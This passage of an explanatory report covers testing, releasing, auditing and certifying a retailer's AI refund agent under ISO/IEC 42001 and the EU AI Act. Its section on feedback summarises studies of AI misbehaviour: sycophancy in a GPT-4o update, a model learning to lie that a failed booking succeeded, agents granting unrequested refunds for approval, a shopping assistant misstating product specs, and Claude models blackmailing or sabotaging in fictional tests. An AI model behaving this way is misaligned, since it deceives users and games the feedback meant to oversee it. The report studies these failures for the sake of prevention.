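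| Breaks | What staff find | What they do |
|---:|---|---|
| 5 | The agent refunds one piece of a set that has a single price | Add a line about sets |
| 2 | The agent matches the description to an item in another order and overpays by more than €250 | Block the release |
| 3 | The agent gets the case right in four of five further runs | Run version 31 five times too, and compare |
| 2 | The stored answer follows an old returns policy, and the new version is right | Correct the stored answer |

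The two overpayments are serious errors by the retailer's definition, and the block on the payment tool wouldn't stop them, because neither sum exceeds the price of the wrong item. The retailer therefore shouldn't release version 32, although it is better on average. The five cases with sets share a cause that engineers can remove. The same cause may affect other returns, since customers return many kinds of sets that the 600 cases don't include.

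Correcting the two stored answers reduces the breaks to ten and improves the statistic. The retailer should check the stored answers behind the 30 fixes just as carefully. Otherwise it would correct only the mistakes that count against the new version.

A narrow correction needs a different standard of proof. Only four of the 600 cases might involve furniture returned after 30 days, so even correcting all four would not produce a statistically significant improvement. For such a change, engineers should require the agent to pass every relevant case, add new cases if there are too few, and use the rest of the set to check whether the change made the agent worse elsewhere.

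### Approval, limited rollout and rollback

Engineers write version 33, which limits the agent to the order in question and includes the line about sets. They rerun all 600 cases because a fix can break something else. A named person then decides whether to release the new version.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a named approver for each release, but it does require top management to assign responsibility for relevant roles, and an auditor can't easily trace a decision without a named approver. The approver should be someone other than the person who wrote the change. They need to see the corrective action the change belongs to, the lists of fixes and breaks with staff's notes, and the plan for undoing the change. Someone who saw only that accuracy had risen from 80% to 83% would have approved version 32. AGENT GYM records who approved each of its correction rules, when, and for which cases.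 Omran and colleagues suggest a second approval from a senior manager for some rules, and require several people to approve permanent changes to the agent.

The new version can first run on copies of live cases without sending money or messages. It then serves a small random share of customers. Random assignment avoids the weakness in Wu and colleagues' comparison, because the customers served by the old and new versions should bring much the same problems. The assignment should be by customer rather than by case, so that somebody who writes twice doesn't get two different policies on sets of pans.

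At 5% of customers, version 33 would handle about 1,000 cases a week. Triggers flag 7.5% of all cases, so the retailer should expect about 75 flags. It could decide beforehand to stop if there are 100 or more, which would very rarely happen by chance. A week at this scale provides little evidence about rare errors and mainly limits the damage they could do. If the new version wrongly paid €300 in 1% of cases, the errors would cost €3,000 in a week at 5% of customers and €60,000 at full scale.

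Rollback means returning to the previous version of the agent, including its model, instructions, tool permissions, search settings and help pages. The retailer should store these together, because restoring only the old instructions might combine them with a payment tool they were never tested with. Anyone on duty should be able to start a rollback, and staff should practise it.

Rolling back the agent doesn't reverse payments already made, so staff have to search the new version's traces for customers it treated wrongly. The 60-day limit for furniture also stays in force, and restoring an older version that still contains the 30-day page would bring back the wrong refusals. If the model is rented, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The retailer should find out the withdrawal date before relying on that version for rollback.

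## When feedback makes the agent worse

A rollback helps only if somebody notices that the new version is worse. A decline is hardest to notice when feedback caused it, because the retailer's scores come from the same customers and reviewers who gave the feedback, and may well have improved.

### Training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

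OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The company trains such updates by scoring the model's responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

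The checks before release had the same weakness. Offline tests looked good, and users in small live trials seemed to like the new version, but no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

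A refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers are owed a refund, and that 90% of customers give a thumbs-up when they get one and 20% when they don't, whether or not they are owed one. An agent that decides every case correctly gets a thumbs-up from 69% of customers, while one that refunds everybody gets 90%, so training on those ratings would reward refunding everybody.

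About five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to deceive users when it is repeatedly trained on their ratings. The model was small and the users were simulated. In one setting, the model tried to book travel and the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

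In a simulated therapy chat, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who would reward it, even when they were just 2% of users. An average score would hide this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims of success, but the model being trained then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

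Those users were language models, and some of the scenarios were unrealistic. Later work with real users found milder effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on whether users would react to a message with a heart. In a live trial, the version that weighted hearts most received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, including some that ended conversations for no reason. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes penalised valid refusals. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so a small and unusual set of reactions affected how the chatbot behaved for everyone.

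Two recent studies cast doubt on the broader claim that sycophancy comes mainly from people's preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between responses. The preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote for the response they prefer, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values. How much people favor agreement evidently depends on who they are and what the researchers ask them to judge.

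*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that a retailer can inherit a sycophantic model from its supplier. It doesn't show that live ratings are safe to train on. The models learned from fixed, published datasets, whereas OpenAI and Meta added reactions from their own users.

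Avoiding customer ratings doesn't remove the risk either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using automated judges. When the judges' criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. An agent can also pick up the habit without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, the models repeated what had earned good feedback at the expense of the customer or the company. One example is a service agent that offers refunds nobody has asked for.

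The retailer should therefore ask reviewers whether the agent followed the returns policy, not whether they like its answer, and use customers' ratings only to choose cases for review. It should also record outcomes, such as whether the money arrived and whether the customer had to write again. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of outcomes with a shopping assistant. When the assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. In one case it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the assistant, satisfaction and benefit both rose. Most of those evaluators were language models, but a study with people also favoured showing the outcome before asking for a rating.

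If the retailer waits two weeks to see what happened, a new version running at full scale will have handled 40,000 cases before the first outcomes arrive, which is another reason for a limited rollout. Outcomes like these also miss overpayments, which customers rarely mention, so the retailer still needs reviewers' verdicts.

### Feedback that covers only some errors

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds and wrongly grants another 100. Of the customers it wrongly refused, 30% complain, but only 1% of those it wrongly paid report the mistake. The retailer receives 30 complaints about refusals and one report of a wrongful payment. Engineers who see only those 31 messages will conclude that the agent is far too strict and make it more generous.

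| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongful grants | 100 | 200 |
| All errors | 200 | 250 |
| Expected complaints and reports | 31 | 17 |

Complaints fall by 45% while errors rise by 25%. If the engineers repeat the exercise, the remaining complaints will again be mostly about refusals, and the engineers will make the agent even more lenient. Tuning only on the nightly program's flags would make the agent stricter, since the program flags only overpayments.

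The retailer can't learn the reporting rates from complaints. If it knew them, it could correct the counts by dividing 30 by 0.3 and 1 by 0.01, which gives 100 errors of each kind. The second estimate would still be very unstable, since there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 overpaid customers would report anything. The weekly random sample doesn't need this correction, because it doesn't depend on customers' reports.

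Feedback also has a gap when the agent or a reviewer blocks an action, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. For example, a customer says a toaster arrived broken, and the agent doubts it and refuses the refund. If the agent had paid, the retailer could have asked for the toaster back and inspected it. Instead, the customer keeps the toaster, and the stored trace contains only the customer's claim about its condition. Reviewers can check whether the agent followed the policy, but they can't determine whether the toaster arrived broken.

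Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow. In their example, everyone would have a good outcome, but the model accepts only a tenth of the population. The other nine-tenths never enter its training data, so retraining makes it more confident in rejecting them, whereas complete data would lead it to accept everyone. The example is an extreme case built for the proof, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

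Fraud detection shows how several gaps add up. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a paper from Mastercard, gives an illustration with 10,000 fraudulent card payments:

| What happens to the fraud | Payments | Still available for training |
|---|---:|---:|
| The network blocks it, so nobody sees the outcome | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports it | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report arrives after training | 1,500 | 2,500 |
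| The report carries the wrong label | 200 | 2,300 |

The next model would learn from less than a quarter of the fraud. Its training data would also overrepresent fraud that people notice and report quickly. In the abstract of a PyData conference talk, Stripe, an online payments company, warns that models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect fraud.

One remedy is to let a few blocked actions through at random. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how Stripe does this. In the simplest version, Stripe allows 5% of the payments it would have blocked and gives each a weight of 20, just as the retailer weights its sampled reviews. If the system would have blocked 100,000 payments, 5,000 go through. If 4,000 of those are fraudulent, the system's rule would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Stripe refines this by allowing more payments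 where the model's prediction is uncertain and very few where fraud is almost certain, and it adjusts the weights to match.

The retailer could do the same with refusals that depend on whether the agent accepts the customer's claim that an item is faulty. If the agent refuses 400 such refunds a week, software could pay 20 of them at random and ask for the items back. If four of those items prove faulty, that suggests about 80 wrongful refusals a week (95% interval roughly 23 to 175) that no reviewer could have found in a trace. The other 16 payments, at €60 each, cost €960. Paying more of the refused refunds would narrow the interval but cost more. The method is unsuitable where one bad action could do serious harm, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

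Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative: training against the worst plausible outcomes for the rejected cases. In a simulated lending system, this came close to the performance of training with complete data. But someone has to set believable limits on how often rejected cases would have turned out well, and a retailer that has never paid a doubtful claim has little basis for doing so.

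### Reviewers' mistakes as training examples

If the retailer trained its agent on the 475 large refunds that reviewers approve each week, the examples would include the 11 or so errors that reviewers miss. Because those errors looked right to a reviewer, the agent would learn to make mistakes that people find hard to spot. Reviewers who see the agent's proposal also tend to repeat it, so some of the agent's own errors become training labels.

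A reviewer's consistent misunderstanding does more damage than scattered mistakes. Suppose reviewer R03 wrongly believes that the retailer never refunds delivery charges. R03 wrote 60 of the 300 corrected outputs, or 20%, an ordinary share in a team of five. But R03 also handles most delivery complaints and wrote 18 of the 20 corrections on that subject. The agent would learn R03's rule almost as if it were company policy.

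A limit on each reviewer's share of the whole training set would miss this, so the limit should apply within each error category. If nobody may supply more than a third of a category, the retailer could use only one of R03's 18 corrections alongside the two from colleagues. It would do better to have colleagues judge 12 of R03's cases without seeing R03's answers, which takes 48 minutes. This is harder in a category that only one person understands well, because the retailer may have to train a second specialist before it can use any of the data.

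Limits also protect against deliberate manipulation. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings of a few hundred responses could change a model's responses to all users. A retailer that trains on customers' ratings therefore needs a limit per customer as well as per reviewer. It should also store the source of every training example so that engineers can remove those from a reviewer or customer who proves unreliable, though this requires another round of training and testing.

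### Corrections that work only on familiar cases

An accurate correction can also teach the agent too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, whose Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests that gave them a reason and an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well.

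| Training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---:|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like these tests made the problem look almost solved on the tests themselves, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without much reducing it in general.

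The researchers got the same improvement on the tests from a dataset of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model was never in the position the tests put it in. The model trained on this smaller dataset also did better on the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the tests rose to 19%.

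Anthropic was testing its own models, and blackmail is very different from kettle refunds. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that training directly on a problem is sensible when the problem is narrow. Deleting an outdated furniture page is a narrow correction that needs no wider lesson. The kettle error is broader, because the retailer may already have compensated a customer with a voucher, a replacement part or a discount. If engineers trained the agent only on earlier refunds, it could score much higher on those cases and still ignore vouchers.

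The training examples should therefore include the reason, which is that all compensation for an item counts towards its price. Engineers should then test the agent on a kind of compensation that they left out of training, such as vouchers. Writing 60 voucher test cases at ten minutes each would take ten hours. Engineers would also have to hold back voucher cases that they could have used to improve the agent.

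The agent can also fail in the opposite way, by applying a lesson too widely. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that remember past cases, includes a scenario in which an agent recalls that customers got full refunds for lost parcels and offers the same to customers who signed for their parcels. In another, an agent reads that people who return many items are cheating and starts refusing them automatically. The voucher tests should therefore include customers who got their voucher as a birthday gift and are still owed the full refund.

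### Keeping evaluation separate from training

The retailer could fill its sealed set by taking a random 100 of the 300 cases in each weekly random sample and permanently keeping them out of training, instructions and examples. All 300 would still count towards the weekly error rate. Each week's sample is new, so it fairly measures the current agent even if engineers learned from last week's, but stored cases stop being a fair measure once engineers train on them.

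The retailer already spends the 6 hours 40 minutes a week needed to review the sealed cases. However, sealing them prevents engineers from learning from the errors they contain, about one a week at an error rate of 1%. Progress is also slow to measure, because after 13 weeks the 1,300 sealed cases would contain about 13 errors, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. Staff should still correct a customer's refund at once. If a sealed case reveals a serious error, the retailer should investigate it immediately and stop using that case to compare versions.

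The people who judge the sealed cases should not also write the training examples. Otherwise, R03 could teach the agent to withhold delivery charges and then mark it correct for doing so. The reported number of delivery errors would fall while more customers lost money. Separation won't help if both groups learned the same wrong rule in a shared training session, so the owner of the returns policy should also check a few of the evaluators' verdicts each month.

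In a team of five, this separation makes holidays and sick leave harder to cover, and it keeps at least one experienced reviewer from writing corrections. The retailer could rotate the roles every few months, as long as nobody evaluates a version trained on their own examples. It would then have to record whose examples went into each version, and sometimes delay a release until an eligible evaluator is available.

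## Internal audit, management review and certification

Keeping evaluators apart from the people who write training examples protects the measurement of the agent. Somebody has to check that the retailer maintains this separation, draws its samples as planned and finishes its corrective actions. ISO/IEC 42001 assigns this work to internal auditors in clause 9.2 and to top management in clause 9.3. An organisation that wants a certificate also pays an outside body to audit it.

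### Internal audit

Clause 9.2 requires the organisation to audit its management system at planned intervals. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Internal Audit Guide for 2026* says these audits must determine whether the system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has implemented and maintained it effectively. The retailer could have a faultless procedure for drawing 300 random cases a week and still fail the audit if reviewers have been swapping long traces for short ones.

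ISMS.online's *AI Audit Checklist* summarises the clause as requiring the organisation to define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose objective and impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records. ISO allows an outside party to carry out an internal audit on the organisation's behalf. At the retailer, the head of the review team shouldn't audit the review records. Somebody from finance could audit them, with help from an engineer who had no part in the changes under audit.

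The standard doesn't set the interval between internal audits, so the retailer could audit sampling, reviewers, corrective actions and releases in turn, one each quarter. The most useful audit work is redoing the team's checks. An auditor who recalculates the 2.5% error rate from the original review records will notice if somebody left out a bad week, which reading the procedure wouldn't reveal. Rereading 30 cases that reviewers accepted takes about two hours and may turn up errors that the team missed.

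### Management review

Top management must then review the system, also at planned intervals. The inputs include the status of actions from earlier reviews, changes in the organisation's circumstances and in interested parties' needs, trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results, and opportunities for improvement. The equivalent list for information security, summarised in The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 9.3.2*, also covers feedback from interested parties and progress in treating risks. The retailer would benefit from including both, since the complaints it receives are feedback from interested parties.

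The review must produce decisions about improvement and about any changes the management system needs, and the organisation must keep evidence of them. Minutes that read "managers noted the report" are poor evidence, because nobody can later find out what changed as a result. A better entry might be:

> Reviewers miss about 30% of planted errors, often because the page doesn't show earlier refunds. The product manager will add these to the page by 31 January, and the review team will then repeat the test. Until then, we accept an estimated 11 wrong large refunds a week.

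An auditor can check every part of that entry.

### One page of measures

Managers can't read 1,000 reviews a week, so they need a summary. The retailer might use five measures.

| Measure | Latest figure | How it can improve while the work doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error rate | 2.5% (95% interval 1.4% to 3.6%) | Reviewers pass doubtful cases or miss more errors |
| Detection rate on planted errors | 35 of 50, or 70% (55% to 82%) | Staff plant obvious errors, or reviewers learn to recognise the copies |
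| Age of open corrective actions | 4 open, 42 days old on average, oldest 95 days | Staff close an action before checking it, or reopen it under a new number |
| Share of causes that recur | 3 of the 12 actions closed over six months ago, or 25% (5% to 57%) | Staff give a returning cause a new name |
| Review backlog | 45 selected cases unread after three working days, about 3 hours' work | Reviewers skim, or staff select fewer cases |

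The error rate should appear next to the detection rate, because the measured error rate also falls when reviewers miss more errors. Similarly, a falling backlog is an improvement only if the number of reviews and the detection rate have not dropped.

An average over a few actions is easy to distort. If staff close the 95-day action and reopen it the same day as a new one, the average age drops from 42 days to 18. Counting each action's age from the date a reviewer first recorded the problem prevents this. The recurrence rate depends even more on judgement. An outdated page about garden tools would have the same cause as the furniture error, but staff could record it as "garden tools page wrong" and keep the rate at 25%. An internal auditor should compare new causes with old ones, and somebody outside the review team should choose which errors to plant.

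The retailer has no industry norm to compare these figures with. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no shared metrics. The technical studies measured errors such as hallucination, but the governance studies did not measure oversight or redress. A detection rate of 70% may be good or poor for refunds, so the retailer has to judge the rate by its own trend and the cost of missed errors.

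### How certification works

A certification body (a company that audits management systems and issues certificates) follows the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additions for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces much of both in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The checklist sets out a three-year certification cycle.

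| Step | When | What the certification body does |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before stage 2 | Examines the design of the system, its documents and the client's readiness |
| Stage 2 | After a review of the stage 1 report | Checks that the client follows its own policies and procedures and that the system works |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year, first within 12 months of the decision | Looks at internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and earlier findings |
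| Recertification | In the third year, before the certificate expires | Assesses the whole system again |

Stage 1 usually takes two days, according to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification body's note for its clients. By stage 2 the client must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review covering the scope, so the retailer can't apply with new procedures it has never used. LRQA normally makes surveillance visits every six months, twice as often as the minimum.

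Auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor. LRQA defines a major one as the absence or failure of part of the management system, or a situation that raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its objectives or requirements. A minor one is a weakness that hasn't significantly affected the system's capability. If the retailer had held no internal audit, that would be a major nonconformity. Three review records without a version number would probably be a minor one, unless they were typical of the rest.

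Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and acted on its cause. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the client's plan to address it. If LRQA finds a major nonconformity during surveillance, it normally makes a special visit within three months, as the first phase of a process that can end in suspension or withdrawal of the certificate.

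Someone who took no part in the audit must make the initial decision to certify. Auditors may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. This can frustrate clients, but an auditor who designed the fix would be judging their own idea a year later.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires each auditor to have at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI, and 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits (ISO, 2025). Auditors also need recent auditing experience, either ten days or three audits of management systems.

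Team leaders normally have to learn under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few such people existed when the standard came out, information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, until the end of 2027. A retailer certified before then may therefore get a lead auditor who knows information security much better than AI. The retailer can ask about the team's experience beforehand and has a right to object to a particular auditor.

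The certification body may not advise its client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management systems, or carry out the client's internal audits under any name. It also may not outsource the audit to another organisation, but it may hire individual auditors. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, they do this every year, and each check includes watching the certification body conduct an audit.

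A retailer may be unable to show an auditor all of its refund agent's traces, because they contain customers' details. It must tell the certification body before the audit what it can't show. If the certification body decides it can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit has to wait until the two agree on access. The retailer could offer traces with the names and addresses removed, as long as the auditor can still match them to the review records.

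The audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. The competence requirements include data science and the monitoring of management systems, but don't specifically require anyone to know how to test human reviewers.

### Following one override

An auditor should choose a case, such as the kettle refund, from the complete list of overrides, because a retailer asked for an example will offer a tidy one.

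| Link in the trail | Evidence the auditor asks for | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Review record, and R07's training and authority | R07 changed €60 to €20 and was entitled to |
| Trace | The stored run | The order record showed the earlier €40 refund |
| Cause | Corrective action 19 | The agent's instructions didn't mention earlier refunds |
| Fix | Release log and a test payment | The payment tool blocks any sum above the unrefunded part of the price |
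| Check | Results from the following weeks | No more overpayments of this kind |

The paperwork is complete, but it records a change only to the payment tool, although the cause was a line missing from the instructions. If the engineers never added that line, customers like this one get nothing instead of the €20 they are owed. The check would not reveal this, because it counted overpayments, which the block had already made impossible.

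The auditor asks for every payment the tool has blocked since the change and finds 14. In five of them, the customer is still waiting for money. The auditor can record a nonconformity against clause 10.2, with the five cases as evidence, and the retailer has to work out what went wrong. By LRQA's definitions, this looks minor. If most of the other overrides the auditor traced also had checks that couldn't fail, it would be hard not to call it major.

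Trails also break earlier. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a vendor's guide, warns that an organisation that hasn't defined an "AI incident" will have an empty incident log by default. It also tells auditors to look for monitoring that detects changes in a system's performance but isn't connected to the incident process. At the retailer, an analyst might see nine errors on the control chart but have no authority to open a corrective action. The guide gives no figures for how often these gaps occur. The later links seem especially likely to break, because a reviewer finishes a record in minutes, while the check falls due weeks later, when the engineers are busy with other work.

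A few intact trails are weak evidence that the rest are intact. If 10% of the retailer's trails were broken, an auditor who followed ten at random would have a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong. They would need to follow 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one broken trail. Overrides include only the errors that reviewers caught, so the auditor should also trace some accepted cases and some planted errors that reviewers missed.

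### Conformity and the safety of the system

A certificate is evidence that an outside auditor examined a sample of the organisation's work and that no major nonconformity was unresolved when the certification body made its decision. It covers the activities within its stated scope and refers to one version of the statement of applicability. It must state that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services, so the retailer can't call its refund agent "ISO certified". Under the general rules, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

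The audit covers more than documents. It also aims to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has met the objectives it set for itself, and LRQA describes functional testing of a sample of controls. For example, an auditor could try to issue an excessive refund through a test copy of the payment tool. But the retailer's objective for the gate requires only a recorded decision on every large refund.

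Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure how much conformity and assurance differ. They turned clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and answered them for Meridian, an invented company that builds and operates mobile robots. For each question, they recorded whether the company conformed and scored its practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: traceability, implementation, monitoring, improvement and integration across the parts of the system. A practice counted as "high assurance" if its scores for monitoring, improvement and integration averaged at least 2.5.

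Meridian conformed on 143 questions (89.9%), but only 49 of those answers (34.3%) reached high assurance. Traceability had the highest average score, 2.78, while monitoring averaged 1.86 and integration 1.65. The company was better at documenting its practices than at checking whether they worked. It did not monitor how its AI models performed in service and had no defined procedures for human oversight.

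The researchers wrote the company's weaknesses and chose the threshold behind these percentages. Other reasonable thresholds and ways of combining the scores gave figures between 22.4% and 46.2%. Seven of Meridian's answers were major nonconformities, which it would have had to correct before it could be certified. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much assurance to expect from a certified company, but they illustrate how a practice can satisfy a clause without much evidence that it works.

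The second case is a real incident from October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath. Remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of their 159 questions from the public record, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities.

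That score is weak evidence about Cruise as a whole, because accident reports concentrate on failures and the researchers knew the outcome. Cruise also wasn't an example of a certified company, so the case can't show that certification failed to prevent an accident. The case is useful because it shows that two major nonconformities can need very different corrections, which a list of failed clauses wouldn't make plain. One concerned the organisation's communication and disclosure, and calls for clearer duties to report. Another concerned the software's decision to move after a collision, and calls for changes to the control logic and tests of it.

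The human oversight finding is the closest to the retailer's situation. Surve and colleagues ask whether remote staff had enough time, authority and technical means to keep the vehicle still. An auditor could similarly ask how long reviewers have at the approval gate, whether they can reject a refund, and whether the payment is really held until they decide. Surve and colleagues recommend technical tests wherever the audit evidence is weak, and don't claim that their method replaces such tests. For the refund agent, these tests include planted errors and the regression set.

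### Who holds certificates

Large AI suppliers were among the early certificate holders. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering four services in November 2024, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. If the retailer built its refund agent on either company's models, the supplier's certificate would be useful evidence of how the supplier manages its part of the work, but it wouldn't cover the retailer's instructions, payment tool or reviewers. The retailer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability before relying on the certificate.

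### Whether certification changes performance

ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so the earliest certificates are just reaching their first renewal. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. The evidence on older standards is better, but it covers different outcomes.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification. Survival and sales are also at most indirect measures of how accurate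 a company's decisions are.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that, across more than 3,700 US facilities, joining the environmental standard ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. This is closer to what the retailer wants to know, because outsiders can check compliance. But regulators were already inspecting these facilities, and nobody inspects a retailer's kettle refunds that way. The effect could easily be smaller where a certificate is the only outside check.

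The most rigorous evidence concerns auditors rather than either standard. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

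Clients choose and pay their certification bodies under ISO/IEC 42001 too. Accreditation and the ban on consulting give these auditors more supervision than the ones in Gujarat had, so the same degree of false reporting seems unlikely. But they still have an incentive to please the client. The experiment suggests a cheap remedy for the retailer's own internal audits: someone else repeats a random few of the auditor's checks, and a manager outside the review team chooses and pays the auditor.

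## What the EU AI Act and its supporting standards add

ISO/IEC 42001 binds only organisations that choose to follow it or agree to do so in a contract. The EU's AI Act is a law, and authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching their main duties on high-risk systems.

The Act places most of these duties on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

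### Which agents are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product-safety law. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

The refund agent probably fits neither description. Annex III covers some decisions about money, such as those on creditworthiness, public benefits and the price of life insurance, but not retail refunds. That could change if the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because this could involve assessing their creditworthiness.

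Annex III does list systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. If the retailer buys an agent that reads 2,000 job applications a month, rejects 1,600 and passes 400 to recruiters, that agent is high-risk.

The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only finds duplicate applications might qualify. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, and judging applicants' suitability from their personal details is usually profiling. A screening agent that does this would therefore remain high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification that also discuss the role of human oversight, according to the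 law firm Arthur Cox (2026).

Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If the retailer used AI to score its reviewers by their speed and verdicts, that system could be high-risk even though the refund agent is not.

Two lighter duties matter for the refund agent. Its provider must ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The retailer must also support the AI literacy of its staff, including its reviewers. The original Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the EU softened this in 2026 because it thought the duty too burdensome, especially for small companies.

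### Current application dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026. According to National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for AI agents used in hiring would have started to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but with the softer wording since July 2026 |
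| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
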